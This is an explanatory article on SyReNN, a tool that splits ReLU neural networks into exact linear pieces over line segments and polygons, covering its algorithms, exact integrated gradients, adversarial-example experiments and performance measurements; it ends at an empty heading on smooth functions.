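# SyReNN: exact linear partitions of neural networks on lines and planes

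## Networks made of linear pieces, and what SyReNN computes

SyReNN is an open-source program for analysing trained neural networks, written by Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur of the University of California, Davis. The user supplies a network and a line segment or flat polygon of possible inputs. SyReNN divides that segment or polygon into pieces and returns the full list. On each piece, the whole network reduces to a single formula (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector). The name, pronounced "siren", stands for "Symbolic Representations of Neural Networks" (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021).

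People usually find out what a network does by running it on examples. But any finite set of examples leaves infinitely many inputs untested, and the network's answer can change between the tested ones. A list of pieces with one formula each describes the network's output for every input on the segment or polygon being studied.

### Layers, ReLU and linear pieces

A neural network is a function from vectors to vectors. For instance, a classifier for handwritten digits takes 784 pixel values and returns ten scores, one per digit. A network is a chain of simpler functions called layers, where each layer's output is the next layer's input. In symbols, f = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₁, with f₁ acting first.

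Many layers are affine functions, meaning that they multiply their input vector by a matrix and add a constant vector. Fully connected layers are affine, with a matrix learned in training. The convolutional layers of image networks are also affine, with a more restricted matrix, and so is batch normalisation once its mean and variance are fixed. A chain of affine functions is itself an affine function, so a network with only affine layers would gain nothing from its depth. Designers therefore put non-affine layers between the affine ones, most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. ReLU replaces the negative numbers in a vector with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so (2, −3, 0.5) becomes (2, 0, 0.5). Each entry belongs to one "unit" of the network, which is active if its number is positive and inactive if not.

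ReLU is not affine on its whole input space, but it is affine on each region where the signs of the vector's entries are fixed. Within such a region, ReLU multiplies the negative entries by zero and the rest by one, which is a matrix multiplication. Each region has flat sides, and in two dimensions it is a quadrant. A function is piecewise-linear if its whole input space divides into finitely many flat-sided convex regions and the function is affine on each. The SyReNN papers mostly write "linear" where the strict mathematical term is "affine".

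Max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each group of entries, is also piecewise-linear, and so are the ReLU variants leaky ReLU and hard tanh. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, give x² as an example of a function that is not piecewise-linear. Its slope changes at every point, so no single affine formula describes it on any interval. Smooth activation functions such as the ordinary tanh are not piecewise-linear for the same reason.

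A chain of piecewise-linear layers is piecewise-linear as a whole. To see why, suppose a function g is followed by a function h. On each of g's regions, g is affine, so the flat borders between h's regions remain flat when traced back through g. These borders divide each region of g into finitely many smaller flat-sided regions. On each smaller region, the chain applies one affine function and then another, and the result is affine. The chain has at most as many regions as the number of g's regions times the number of h's regions. Repeating the argument layer by layer covers the whole network.

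Finding the regions is harder than knowing that they exist, because one has to follow the actual values through the layers. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the small example y = ReLU(4·ReLU(−3x − 1) + 2). The inner ReLU switches at x = −1/3. The outer one would add a break wherever 4·ReLU(−3x − 1) + 2 crosses zero, but that quantity never falls below 2. The function therefore has two pieces, −12x − 2 to the left of −1/3 and the constant 2 to the right. We could not have worked this out from the outer layer alone, and with hundreds of units we need a program to trace the values.

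### The definition of the partition

Here, a polytope is a bounded shape with flat sides and no dents. In one dimension it is a segment, and in two it is a convex polygon. Its vertices are its corners, or the two ends of a segment. They determine the polytope, because it is the smallest convex shape that contains them. The input region is the segment or polygon that the user wants to examine, and it can lie in a space with many dimensions. For example, *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur, 2023) examined the triangle between three drawings of the digit 5, each a point in 784-dimensional space. Every point of that triangle is a blend of the three drawings.

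Given a piecewise-linear function f and an input region X, the partition is a finite set of shapes P₁, …, Pₙ that meets these conditions:

- every Pᵢ is a bounded convex polytope;
- the Pᵢ together cover X exactly, and overlap only along their boundaries;
- on every Pᵢ, f is affine.

The papers call this set the "symbolic representation" of f on X. Without the last condition, X itself would count as a one-piece partition, which would give no information about f. The definition does not require the fewest possible pieces, so cutting a linear region in two gives another valid partition.

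The definition in the 2019 report also paired each polytope with its affine function. The 2021 version lists only the polytopes. This loses no information about outputs on X, because the network's values at the two ends of a segment, or at three corners of a polygon, determine the affine function there.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the definition with a network that has one input, three ReLU units and one output:

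f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), on X = [−1, 2].

The first unit switches at x = 1 and the other two at x = 0, which leaves three intervals.

| Linear region | ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | 0 | 0 | −x | x |
| [0, 1] | 0 | x | 0 | −x |
| [1, 2] | x − 1 | x | 0 | −1 |

The graph climbs from −1 to 0, drops back to −1 and then stays flat. An affine function on a segment reaches its maximum at an endpoint, so we can check whether f ever rises above zero on X by evaluating it at −1, 0, 1 and 2. The values are −1, 0, −1 and −1, so f does not rise above zero anywhere on X. Checking only the two ends of X would give −1 both times and miss the maximum of 0.

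In the 2019 report's two-dimensional example, a made-up network uses a place's three coordinates to predict whether an insect could live there. The network has four ReLU units, so sixteen patterns of active and inactive units are conceivable. The input region is a square plot at sea level whose sides have length 3. One unit is inactive over the entire plot, and the lines where the other three switch between active and inactive cut the square into six polygons. Any border between "habitable" and "uninhabitable" is straight within a polygon and can bend only where it passes into the next one.

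### Why lines and planes

Sixteen patterns are easy to list, but the number doubles with each additional unit. Most patterns never occur for any input, but a method that is exact over the full input space may still face exponentially many regions. Sotoudeh and colleagues cite an earlier exact method that took several minutes to find 1,250 full-dimensional regions, while SyReNN finds tens of thousands of two-dimensional ones in under a second. The two times aren't directly comparable, because a full-dimensional region is a much more complicated object than a polygon, but they do show how much computing time the extra dimensions can add.

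The common alternative gives up exactness. DeepPoly, a verification method from 2019, bounds each output of the network above and below by affine functions that hold over the whole region under study. These bounds are fast to compute and always contain the true output, but they can be too loose to answer the question. Interval arithmetic, the crudest method of this kind, shows the effect on the example above. For x between −1 and 2, the three ReLU terms lie in [0, 1], [0, 2] and [0, 1]. Combining these ranges as if the terms varied independently puts f between −3 and 1, while its true range is −1 to 0, so the calculation cannot rule out positive values that f never takes. DeepPoly's bounds are tighter, but it loses information in the same general way.

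SyReNN is both exact and fast because it restricts the input region to one or two dimensions. A line or plane passes through only some of the network's linear regions, so SyReNN never has to list the others. Sotoudeh and Thakur called this choice "relatively unexplored" in 2021, when most analyses traded precision against speed without regard to dimension.

Restricting the analysis to lines and planes does no harm for some questions, such as how a classifier's output changes as fog thickens over one photograph, because the inputs in question lie on a line. For other questions, a plane contains only a sample of the relevant inputs. An exact result on a plane covers every point on that plane but none outside it, so a network that is correct everywhere on ten planes may still give wrong outputs between them.

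The ACAS Xu networks, the standard test case in this literature, advise an aircraft how to avoid colliding with another aircraft, the "intruder". Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of the two planes. It chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The hidden units allow, in principle, 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, a 91-digit number. To get a two-dimensional region, Sotoudeh and Thakur fix both speeds and the intruder's relative heading, and vary only the intruder's relative position. This produces a map showing the aircraft, coloured by advisory, on which the network has between about 30,000 and 40,000 linear regions. Changing one of the speeds produces a different map, which requires a separate run.

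### From ExactLine to the present code

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, NeurIPS 2019) introduced ExactLine, an algorithm for line segments. Their other 2019 report extended the idea to polygons and tried using it to map ACAS Xu, check the safety of controllers and repair faulty networks. The 2021 paper, for the TACAS conference on software verification tools, presented SyReNN, which combines the two methods and uses ExactLine for segments. The 2023 journal version, written with Zhe Tao, adds an algorithm for graphics processors (GPUs) and describes a generalisation to any number of dimensions, though the tool still accepts only segments and polygons.

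SyReNN consists of a C++ server that does the heavy computation and a Python library, pysyrenn, that sends it requests, so the server can run on a more powerful machine than the user's own. The library reads networks in ONNX, a widely used exchange format, and in the text format of ERAN, the verification project that includes DeepPoly. It sends the server the network's layers one at a time, then the vertices of the input region. For a segment, SyReNN returns the points where the network's formula may change, and for a polygon, it returns a list of smaller polygons, each given by its vertices. Helper functions compute feature attributions and decision boundaries for users who don't want to work with the partition directly.

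SyReNN supports all the piecewise-linear layers named so far, plus a layer that joins the outputs of two others, for networks that branch. To add a new piecewise-linear layer, a programmer has to supply only the function and the flat borders between its regions, because SyReNN already includes the splitting code. Support for recurrent networks, which feed their output back into themselves, was still future work in 2021.

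The program uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so its partitions are exact only up to rounding error, which can put a vertex slightly out of place. According to the README of *SyReNN*, this matters most when the input region contains the origin, because many units are then close to zero, the border between active and inactive. Anyone who needs certainty can recheck the result with higher-precision numbers.

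The code is free to use and modify under the MIT licence, with the GPU version in a separate repository. It does not look actively maintained. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source packages, listed two releases of pysyrenn, the newer of which was more than three years old by June 2024. In March 2026 the README still listed version 4.0.0 of the build program Bazel as a requirement and Python 3.7.4 as the only version tested, although Python's developers stopped supporting the 3.7 series in 2023. The repository was still public in March 2026, on the GitHub page of Thakur's research team, the Davis Automated Reasoning Group, which also hosts two later tools for network repair. The team's website listed the analysis and repair of networks as a current project in November 2026, so the research seems to have continued with newer programs. Anyone who wants to run SyReNN today will probably have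 to recreate an old software environment, and the Docker container in the repository is likely to be the easiest way to do that.

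## Splitting a line, and exact integrated gradients

ExactLine works through the network one layer at a time. Every point on the input segment from Q to R has the form Q + α(R − Q) for some ratio α between 0 and 1, so one number locates a breakpoint, even when Q and R are images with thousands of pixel values. ExactLine starts with no breakpoints. Each layer may add some, and the list after the last layer gives the partition.

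An affine layer adds no breakpoints to the line. It maps a straight segment to another straight segment (or to a single point) and preserves the ratios along it, so a point a third of the way from Q to R ends up a third of the way along the new segment. ExactLine therefore only has to compute where the layer maps the two endpoints.

A ReLU layer adds a breakpoint wherever a coordinate changes sign. Coordinate i moves steadily from Qᵢ to Rᵢ, so it changes sign at most once. Setting Qᵢ + α(Rᵢ − Qᵢ) to zero gives the ratio:

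α = −Qᵢ / (Rᵢ − Qᵢ)

ExactLine computes this ratio for every coordinate, discards those outside the segment and sorts the rest. No coordinate changes sign between two neighbouring breakpoints, so ReLU is affine there.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the rule with a made-up network that computes a loan applicant's approval score and extra premium from age and income. Their line runs from age 20 and $30,000 a year to age 30 and $50,000. Just before the ReLU layer, the score goes from −1 to 2 and the premium from 4 to −2. After the ReLU, the score therefore stays at zero until a third of the way along, at about age 23.3, and the premium reaches zero two thirds of the way along, at about 26.7. These two points split the line into three segments.

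### From one layer to the whole network

After the first ReLU layer, the line has usually bent into a chain of straight segments. ExactLine applies the same rule to each segment separately, then maps each new breakpoint back to the original input line. The earlier layers together are affine on each segment, so they preserve ratios along it. If a segment came from the stretch of input from P to P′, and the new breakpoint lies at ratio β along the segment, the matching input is P + β(P′ − P).

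Take y = ReLU(1 − 2·ReLU(x)) for x between −1 and 1:

1. The inner ReLU receives values from −1 to 1, which cross zero at ratio 1/2. The first breakpoint is x = 0.
2. The affine step multiplies by −2 and adds 1. On [−1, 0] the result is always 1. On [0, 1] it falls from 1 to −1.
3. The outer ReLU adds nothing on [−1, 0]. On [0, 1] the crossing ratio is −1/(−1 − 1) = 1/2, and the point halfway from 0 to 1 is x = 0.5.

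The function is 1 up to x = 0, then 1 − 2x, then 0 from x = 0.5 onwards. Applying the second ratio to the whole line instead of to its own segment would have wrongly put the second breakpoint at 0. The inner ReLU maps the segment from −1 to 0 to a single value, so there is no ratio to trace back, and ExactLine keeps the segment's two endpoints.

ExactLine handles max pooling similarly. It follows the line until another entry in the group overtakes the largest one, records a breakpoint there and continues with the new largest entry.

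A reviewer of Sotoudeh and Thakur's NeurIPS paper found the algorithm so straightforward that it was hard to believe nobody had used it before. That seems fair, and the paper's measurements using the algorithm are more interesting than the algorithm itself.

### How many segments, and how long it takes

A ReLU layer with d units cuts one segment into at most d + 1 pieces. The next layer can cut each of those into up to d + 1 pieces, so l layers leave at most (d + 1)ˡ segments, which is of order dˡ. For three layers of 100 units, the bound is about a million. It grows quickly with depth but is far below the 2¹⁰⁰ sign patterns possible in just one of those layers.

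Real networks stay far below the bound, because most units keep the same sign along the whole line. In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur ran SyReNN on 100 lines for each of three convolutional networks on a desktop processor. The 100 lines took 20.8 seconds in total for the small network, 183.3 for the medium one and 615.5 for the large one, or between 0.2 and about 6 seconds per line. Networks built for ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs, take much longer. In their 2019 work, large ones took over an hour, mainly because of their max-pooling layers. Storing a network's internal values at thousands of breakpoints can take hundreds of gigabytes, so the program cuts the line into shorter stretches when memory runs low.

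### Integrated gradients as a finite sum

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a high score for "cat", and we want to know which pixels were responsible. The gradient tells us how fast the score changes as each pixel changes, but only near that photograph. A tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, uses the example of a function that equals x up to 0.8 and stays at 0.8 after that. At x = 1 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only input and raised the output to 0.8.

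Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method called integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight path. The path starts at a baseline x′, often a black image, and ends at the actual input x. If F is the network's output for the class in question, the score of feature i is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

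In the tutorial's example, with baseline 0, x gets a score of 0.8. The scores of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

Programs usually approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points. A left sum includes the baseline but not the input, a right sum does the reverse, and the trapezoidal rule averages the two sums.

ExactLine removes the need to approximate. On each segment of a ReLU network the gradient is constant, so one evaluation at the midpoint is enough. Let P₁ = x′, P₂, …, Pₙ = x be the ends and breakpoints in order from baseline to input, and write Pᵣ,ᵢ for feature i of point Pᵣ. The integral becomes:

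IGᵢ(x) = Σᵣ (Pᵣ₊₁,ᵢ − Pᵣ,ᵢ) × ∂F(½(Pᵣ + Pᵣ₊₁))/∂xᵢ, for r = 1 to n − 1

This formula uses the subtraction order from the NeurIPS paper. The 2021 paper has the opposite order, which would reverse the sign of every score.

The argument needs the whole gradient to be constant on each segment, but the definition of a partition only requires the network to be affine along the line. The gradient also includes slopes in directions that leave the line, and these can change within a segment. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) is zero everywhere on the line x₂ = 0, so a single segment satisfies the definition, yet the slope in the x₂ direction jumps from 0 to 1 at x₁ = 0. ExactLine's own output avoids this problem because it adds a breakpoint wherever any unit changes sign, but a user who merges neighbouring segments to shorten the list could make the calculation wrong.

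The sum is exact for a network's raw scores. Many classifiers turn these scores into probabilities with a smooth function called softmax, so the gradient of a probability varies within a segment.

### A small example of sampling error

For the earlier function f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with baseline −1 and input 2, the slopes on the three unit-length segments are 1, −1 and 0. The exact integrated gradient is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, which matches f(2) − f(−1) = 0.

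A left sum with four samples uses the slopes at −1, −0.25, 0.5 and 1.25, which are 1, 1, −1 and 0. Their average is 0.25, and multiplying by the path length of 3 gives 0.75. The trapezoidal rule with four intervals gives 0.375, which halves the error. A right sum, which uses the slopes at −0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and 2, gives the correct value of 0 by luck.

This example shows that the trapezoidal rule isn't always better than left and right sums, which a reviewer of Sotoudeh and Thakur's paper had asked about. The trapezoidal rule has a large advantage on smooth functions, where its error shrinks as 1/n² with n samples. But the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at breakpoints, so the error of all three rules generally shrinks only as 1/n. Textbook error bounds often exclude such jumps. For instance, *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a bound for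 the right sum that holds only if the gradient changes at a limited rate.

### How large the errors were on real images

The usual advice is to add samples until completeness roughly holds. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this advice on three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For every test image, they computed exact scores against a black baseline, then approximated them using a left sum with the recommended number of samples. The average relative errors were 25%, 24% and 45% for the small, medium and large networks.

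The completeness check missed these errors because it tests only the sum of the scores. If one pixel's score is too high and another's is too low by the same amount, the sum is still right. So the error in the sum can be much smaller than the errors in the individual scores.

They then counted how many samples each rule needed to come within 5% of the exact scores. They required the result to stay within 5% for up to five further samples, to rule out chance matches.

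| Network | Segments (exact method) | Left sum | Right sum | Trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

These per-image averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 samples, which makes sampling look somewhat better than it was. The trapezoidal rule reduced the number of samples per image by 20–40% on average, but for every network it did worse than the other two on some images.

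The exact method needs one gradient per segment, so on the large network it takes about 60 times as much computation as a trapezoidal sum that is accurate to 5%. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend it outright only for smaller networks, where it takes a few seconds at most. For larger ones, they suggest computing exact scores on a test set to find out how many samples are enough, then using that number. Another reviewer wanted evidence that exact scores produce better pictures of what the network relies on, but the published experiments measure only numerical error.

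### Whether practice changed

In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote that their result had led the official implementation of integrated gradients to adopt the trapezoidal rule. The implementation's README, *Integrated Gradients* by Dhamdhere, Mudrakarta and colleagues, doesn't mention an integration rule, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Other software did move away from left sums. TensorFlow's tutorial uses the trapezoidal rule and warns that an accurate result can take thousands of steps. The *Integrated Gradients* page for Xplique, another explanation library, says it uses the trapezoidal rule because it is more accurate than a left sum. Captum, a library for PyTorch, defaults to Gauss–Legendre quadrature with 50 steps, according to its own *Integrated Gradients* page.

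Approximation error is still a problem, and its size varies so much between networks that a default of 50 steps could be ample for one and far too few for another. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured the completeness gap on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs with InceptionV3, an image classifier. The gap was 71% of the true total with 16 samples, 17% with 64 and 7% with 128. Placing the 16 samples where the gradient changes fastest, mostly near the dark end of the path, cut the gap to 40%, but with 128 samples the placement made almost no difference. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports a gap below 1% with as few as 8 steps when splitting a network's output among 16,384 internal paths. By contrast, *XU-RS* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a language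 model and uses 512 points for most of its 128 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five.

Some recent methods avoid the approximation. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces ReLU with a quadratic function in graph neural networks. The gradient along the path is then a polynomial of known degree, so evaluating it at eight well-chosen points gives the exact integral for the paper's four-block network. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on four of the five datasets and rose on the fifth. Like ExactLine, the method relies on a known form of the function, but the user has to train a new network that has that form. *IG-Lens* (2026) credits each step along the path with the actual change in output, so its scores add up to the total change with any number of steps. This works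 because the method scores whole layers of a language model. Dividing the change among individual input features would still require an integral.

Swain and Singhi object that ExactLine needs about 14,000 gradients per image on large models, which matches the table above, and that it doesn't work on most standard architectures. The second objection is too strong for ResNet, a family of image classifiers they count among those architectures, because *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) classes ResNet101 as piecewise-linear. But the same paper describes smooth activation functions as the norm in modern designs, and ExactLine can't give exact scores for networks that use them.

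### Testing an explanation of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly to a person, so that a network misclassifies it. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that such examples exist because networks are too linear. If the output follows one affine formula around an image, many tiny pixel changes that all push the output the same way can add up to a large effect. Their "fast gradient sign method" uses this idea by taking the gradient at the original image and changing every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the gradient's sign.

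In its strict form, the explanation requires the original and altered images to lie in the same linear region. Sotoudeh and Thakur checked this by running ExactLine on the line between them. They counted the regions crossed per unit of distance and did the same for a random change of the same size. The lines crossed many regions, and the adversarial direction usually crossed more than the random one. For normally trained networks, the median ratio of adversarial to random was 1.36 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 1.78 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST result is less consistent, because the adversarial direction crossed no more regions than the random one for about a quarter of the images.

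A weaker form of the explanation could hold even when the line crosses many regions, if neighbouring regions have nearly the same slopes and one affine formula remains a good approximation. To test this, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in every region along the line, weighting longer regions more heavily. The average difference was over 250%. This is strong evidence against the weaker form too, at least for these networks, though a few images with very small starting gradients can inflate an average of relative differences.

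In the same counts, normally trained networks had about three times as many regions along adversarial directions as networks trained with DiffAI, which uses guaranteed bounds on the output during training to make networks resist adversarial examples (median ratios of 3.05 on MNIST and 3.37 on CIFAR-10). PGD, which trains on adversarial examples themselves, had a smaller effect on CIFAR-10 (a ratio of 1.48). On MNIST the ratio was 0.88, so the PGD network had slightly more regions than the normal one, which doesn't fit the paper's general conclusion that adversarial training makes networks more linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer regions makes a network robust, whether robustness reduces the number of regions, or whether something else causes both.

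## Splitting a polygon, and how far the method scales

SyReNN works through a polygon layer by layer, as ExactLine does with a line. A unit that changes sign now divides the input region along a straight cut instead of at a single point. For every corner, the program keeps the corner's position in the input space and the values that the layers so far produce there. An affine layer changes only the values. At a ReLU layer, SyReNN puts the current polygons in a queue and repeats these steps until the queue is empty:

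1. Take a polygon and compute every unit's input at each corner.
2. If some unit is positive at one corner and negative at another, cut the polygon where that unit is zero and return both halves to the queue.
3. Otherwise, move the polygon to the finished list.

The finished polygons then go on to the next layer.

Checking the corners is enough because each unit's input is an affine function on the polygon, and such a function has its largest and smallest values at corners. A cut creates just two new corners, since a straight line crosses the boundary of a convex polygon at two points. If a unit has value a at corner V and value b, of opposite sign, at the next corner W, the new corner is

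V + a/(a − b) × (W − V),

which is ExactLine's formula applied to one edge. The loop must end, because the unit behind a cut has a constant sign on both halves and no other unit can gain a sign change.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's published pseudocode contains a slip that matters to anyone reimplementing the method. When assigning the old corners to the two halves, it tests each corner's position in the input space instead of the layer's values at that corner.

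### A triangle and two layers

Take the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a ReLU layer with two units whose inputs are x₁ − 1 and x₂ − 0.5. The first unit's input is −1, 1 and −1 at the three corners, so SyReNN cuts the triangle along x₁ = 1. The cut adds corners at (1, 0) and (1, 1), leaving a quadrilateral on the left and a smaller triangle on the right.

The second unit changes sign on both pieces, so cutting along x₂ = 0.5 splits each in two, giving four polygons. The cut adds the corners (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5) on the left, and (1, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.5) on the right. The last column of the table gives ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) − 0.25, the input to a unit in the next layer.

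| Corners | First unit | Second unit | Input to the next layer's unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.5), (0, 0.5) | inactive | inactive | −0.25 |
| (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (1, 1), (0, 2) | inactive | active | x₂ − 0.75 |
| (1, 0), (2, 0), (1.5, 0.5), (1, 0.5) | active | inactive | x₁ − 1.25 |
| (1, 0.5), (1.5, 0.5), (1, 1) | active | active | x₁ + x₂ − 1.75 |

The new unit is negative everywhere on the first polygon, so that polygon stays whole. The unit cuts each of the other three in two, for a total of seven polygons. Its border runs from (1.25, 0) up to (1.25, 0.5), diagonally to (1, 0.75) and then left to (0, 0.75). A unit in the first layer always has a straight border, but a deeper unit's border can bend wherever it meets an earlier unit's border, so a single deep unit can cut many polygons at once.

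### Corners instead of inequalities

A program can store a polygon as a list of corners or as a set of inequalities, one for each side. Inequalities make cutting trivial, because each half gets one more inequality. But to find out whether a unit's line crosses the polygon, the program must solve a linear program, which means finding the largest value of an affine function under a set of constraints. For a polygon in the pixel space of an image, that problem has hundreds or thousands of variables, even though the polygon is flat.

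Affine layers are even harder to handle with inequalities. To map corners through the layer, the program multiplies each one by the layer's matrix and adds the constant vector, but to map inequalities it has to rewrite every constraint in terms of the layer's outputs and eliminate the old variables. The standard procedure, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, is doubly exponential in the worst case. Inverting the matrix would avoid the elimination, but the weight matrices of trained networks almost never have an inverse.

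SyReNN therefore stores a polygon's corners in counter-clockwise order. Neighbours in the list are the ends of an edge, so the program doesn't need to store the edges separately. This representation is also less sensitive to rounding, because a small error in a corner moves that corner only slightly, while the effect of a small error in an edge's slope grows with distance along the edge.

Sotoudeh and Thakur measured the difference in 2023 on an ACAS Xu network. An off-the-shelf elimination program took over 0.1 seconds to carry one polygon, stored as inequalities, through the first layer. At that rate, 30,000 polygons would take almost an hour. To avoid elimination, they also used Gurobi, a commercial linear-programming solver, to check whether each unit in turn could be active. Gurobi took over 0.3 seconds to find a single linear region. SyReNN found all of the roughly 30,000 regions in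 about 0.1 seconds.

A purpose-built program using inequalities would presumably do better than these two. SyReNN's time also varies a lot between papers. In 2021 it took 10 to 13 seconds on maps with the same numbers of regions, but an hour is still a few hundred times longer than that.

### How many polygons there can be

In the best case, no unit changes sign on any polygon, and the program only has to check the corners. Sotoudeh and Thakur call the worst case exponential, reasoning that the algorithm might cut every polygon along every unit's line. Within one layer, plane geometry rules this out. For example, three lines divide a polygon into at most seven parts, while doubling the number of parts with each line would give eight.

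The general count is a standard one. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines, which divide it into at most k stretches. Each stretch cuts one existing part in two, so the k-th line adds at most k parts. Starting from one polygon, m lines therefore give at most

1 + (1 + 2 + … + m) = 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2

parts. For a layer of 100 units this is 5,051. In the next layer, every unit's input is again affine on each part, so the same bound applies to each part separately. With L layers of m units, the total is at most (1 + m + m(m − 1)/2)ᴸ. The growth is quadratic in the width of a layer and exponential only in depth.

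Real networks stay far below even this bound. For one MNIST network that Sotoudeh and Thakur tested, with two hidden layers of 100 units, the formula gives a bound of about 25 million polygons, but SyReNN found 7,852.

Some theory explains this. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved in 2019 that the expected number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of units when the weights are random, as they are before training. Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, cite the same work for the observation that actual counts grow linearly with the number of units. Neither result guarantees a small count for a particular trained network, so a user has to run the program to find out.

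The number of regions depends on the type of network as well as its size. In *SplineCam*, Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) counted regions on the same plane for a fully connected and a convolutional network. On MNIST, the fully connected network had 318 regions and the convolutional one had 8,814, although the convolutional network had fewer parameters. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the counts were 1,364 and 28,222. They attribute the difference to convolutional layers applying the same weights at many positions in the image, so that each set of weights makes many cuts.

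### The GPU version and its timings

The original algorithm finishes one polygon before starting the next, which suits a multicore CPU. The GPU version, which the 2023 paper calls "batched", takes one unit at a time and applies it to all the polygons together. The GPU computes the unit's sign at every corner, finds the edges whose ends have opposite signs, and calculates the new corners. The CPU then assembles the halves. The corner coordinates stay in the GPU's memory throughout, because copying them back and forth would take time.

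Sotoudeh and Thakur timed both versions on one triangle of images for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. A fully connected network named 9 × 200 has nine layers, with 200 units in each hidden layer.

| Network | Units | Linear regions | CPU, original (s) | GPU, batched (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3 × 100 | 210 | 7,852 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| MNIST 9 × 200 | 1,610 | 460,236 | 5.40 | 1.76 | 3.07 |
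| MNIST 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 665,990 | 78.27 | 3.70 | 21.15 |
| MNIST convolutional | 3,604 | 430,502 | 9.12 | 4.04 | 2.26 |
| CIFAR-10 4 × 100 | 410 | 37,682 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 9 × 200 | 1,810 | 1,523,301 | 25.28 | 4.70 | 5.37 |
| CIFAR-10 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 295,888 | 19.60 | 1.92 | 10.20 |

The number of units is a poor guide to the number of regions. The network with 1.5 million regions has 1,810 units, while a wider and shallower one with 3,000 units has about a fifth as many regions on the same triangle. The two matching MNIST networks show the opposite order, so these results don't show that depth matters more than width. The convolutional network has fewer regions here than the 6 × 500 one, so the SplineCam result doesn't hold for every pair of networks. With only one triangle per data set, we can't tell how much of this depends on the images chosen.

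On the two smallest networks the GPU is slower, probably because starting its calculations takes longer than the calculations themselves. On the network with the 21-fold speed-up, the gain comes mostly from faster matrix multiplication. The original version spent about 67 of its 78 seconds there in the affine layers, which took the GPU almost no time. Splitting time fell from 10.8 seconds to 3.7, a 2.9-fold speed-up. Across the five larger networks, splitting was 1.2 to 3.7 times as fast on the GPU.

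The batched method is only worth using with a GPU. On a CPU, it took 94.69 seconds for the convolutional network, about ten times as long as the original method, and was faster than the original on only one of the seven networks.

The paper also reports that the largest run called the splitting routine 814 million times. Each real cut adds one polygon, so 1.5 million regions require only about 1.5 million cuts. Most of the calls presumably found nothing to divide, and much of the running time may have gone to them.

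### More than two dimensions

The method extends to solids and shapes of any higher dimension. To cut a solid with a plane, the program first cuts each flat face by cutting the face's edges. It then collects the pieces on each side of the plane and closes each part with a new face along the cut. In four dimensions, the faces are solids, so the procedure has one more level.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this and found that keeping track of all the faces took too much work. A polygon's edges follow from the order of its corners, but they know of no similarly compact record for higher dimensions. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and a program has to update its lists of all three after every cut. In 2021 they hoped that GPUs might make up for the overhead. The 2023 paper, which includes a GPU algorithm, still describes the overhead as too large.

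A better record of the faces would solve only part of the problem, because the number of regions also rises steeply with dimension. One layer of 100 units can cut a polygon into at most 5,051 parts, a solid into 166,751, and a five-dimensional region into about 79 million. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so even that small network is a difficult case if all its inputs vary at once.

### Rounding and the word "exact"

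Besides misplacing corners, floating-point rounding can give a unit's value the wrong sign at a corner where the true value is extremely close to zero. SyReNN may then miss a thin sliver of a region or create one that doesn't exist. This hardly matters for a picture of decision boundaries, but it could matter for a safety proof, which relies on every region being in the list.

Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest rechecking the result at higher precision or changing the server code to use exact fractions. They also considered enlarging each shape slightly, as DeepPoly does, so that it certainly contains the true one. But enlarging a flat polygon in every direction turns it into a thin high-dimensional body, which the two-dimensional algorithm can't process in the next layer.

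### Smooth functions and transformers

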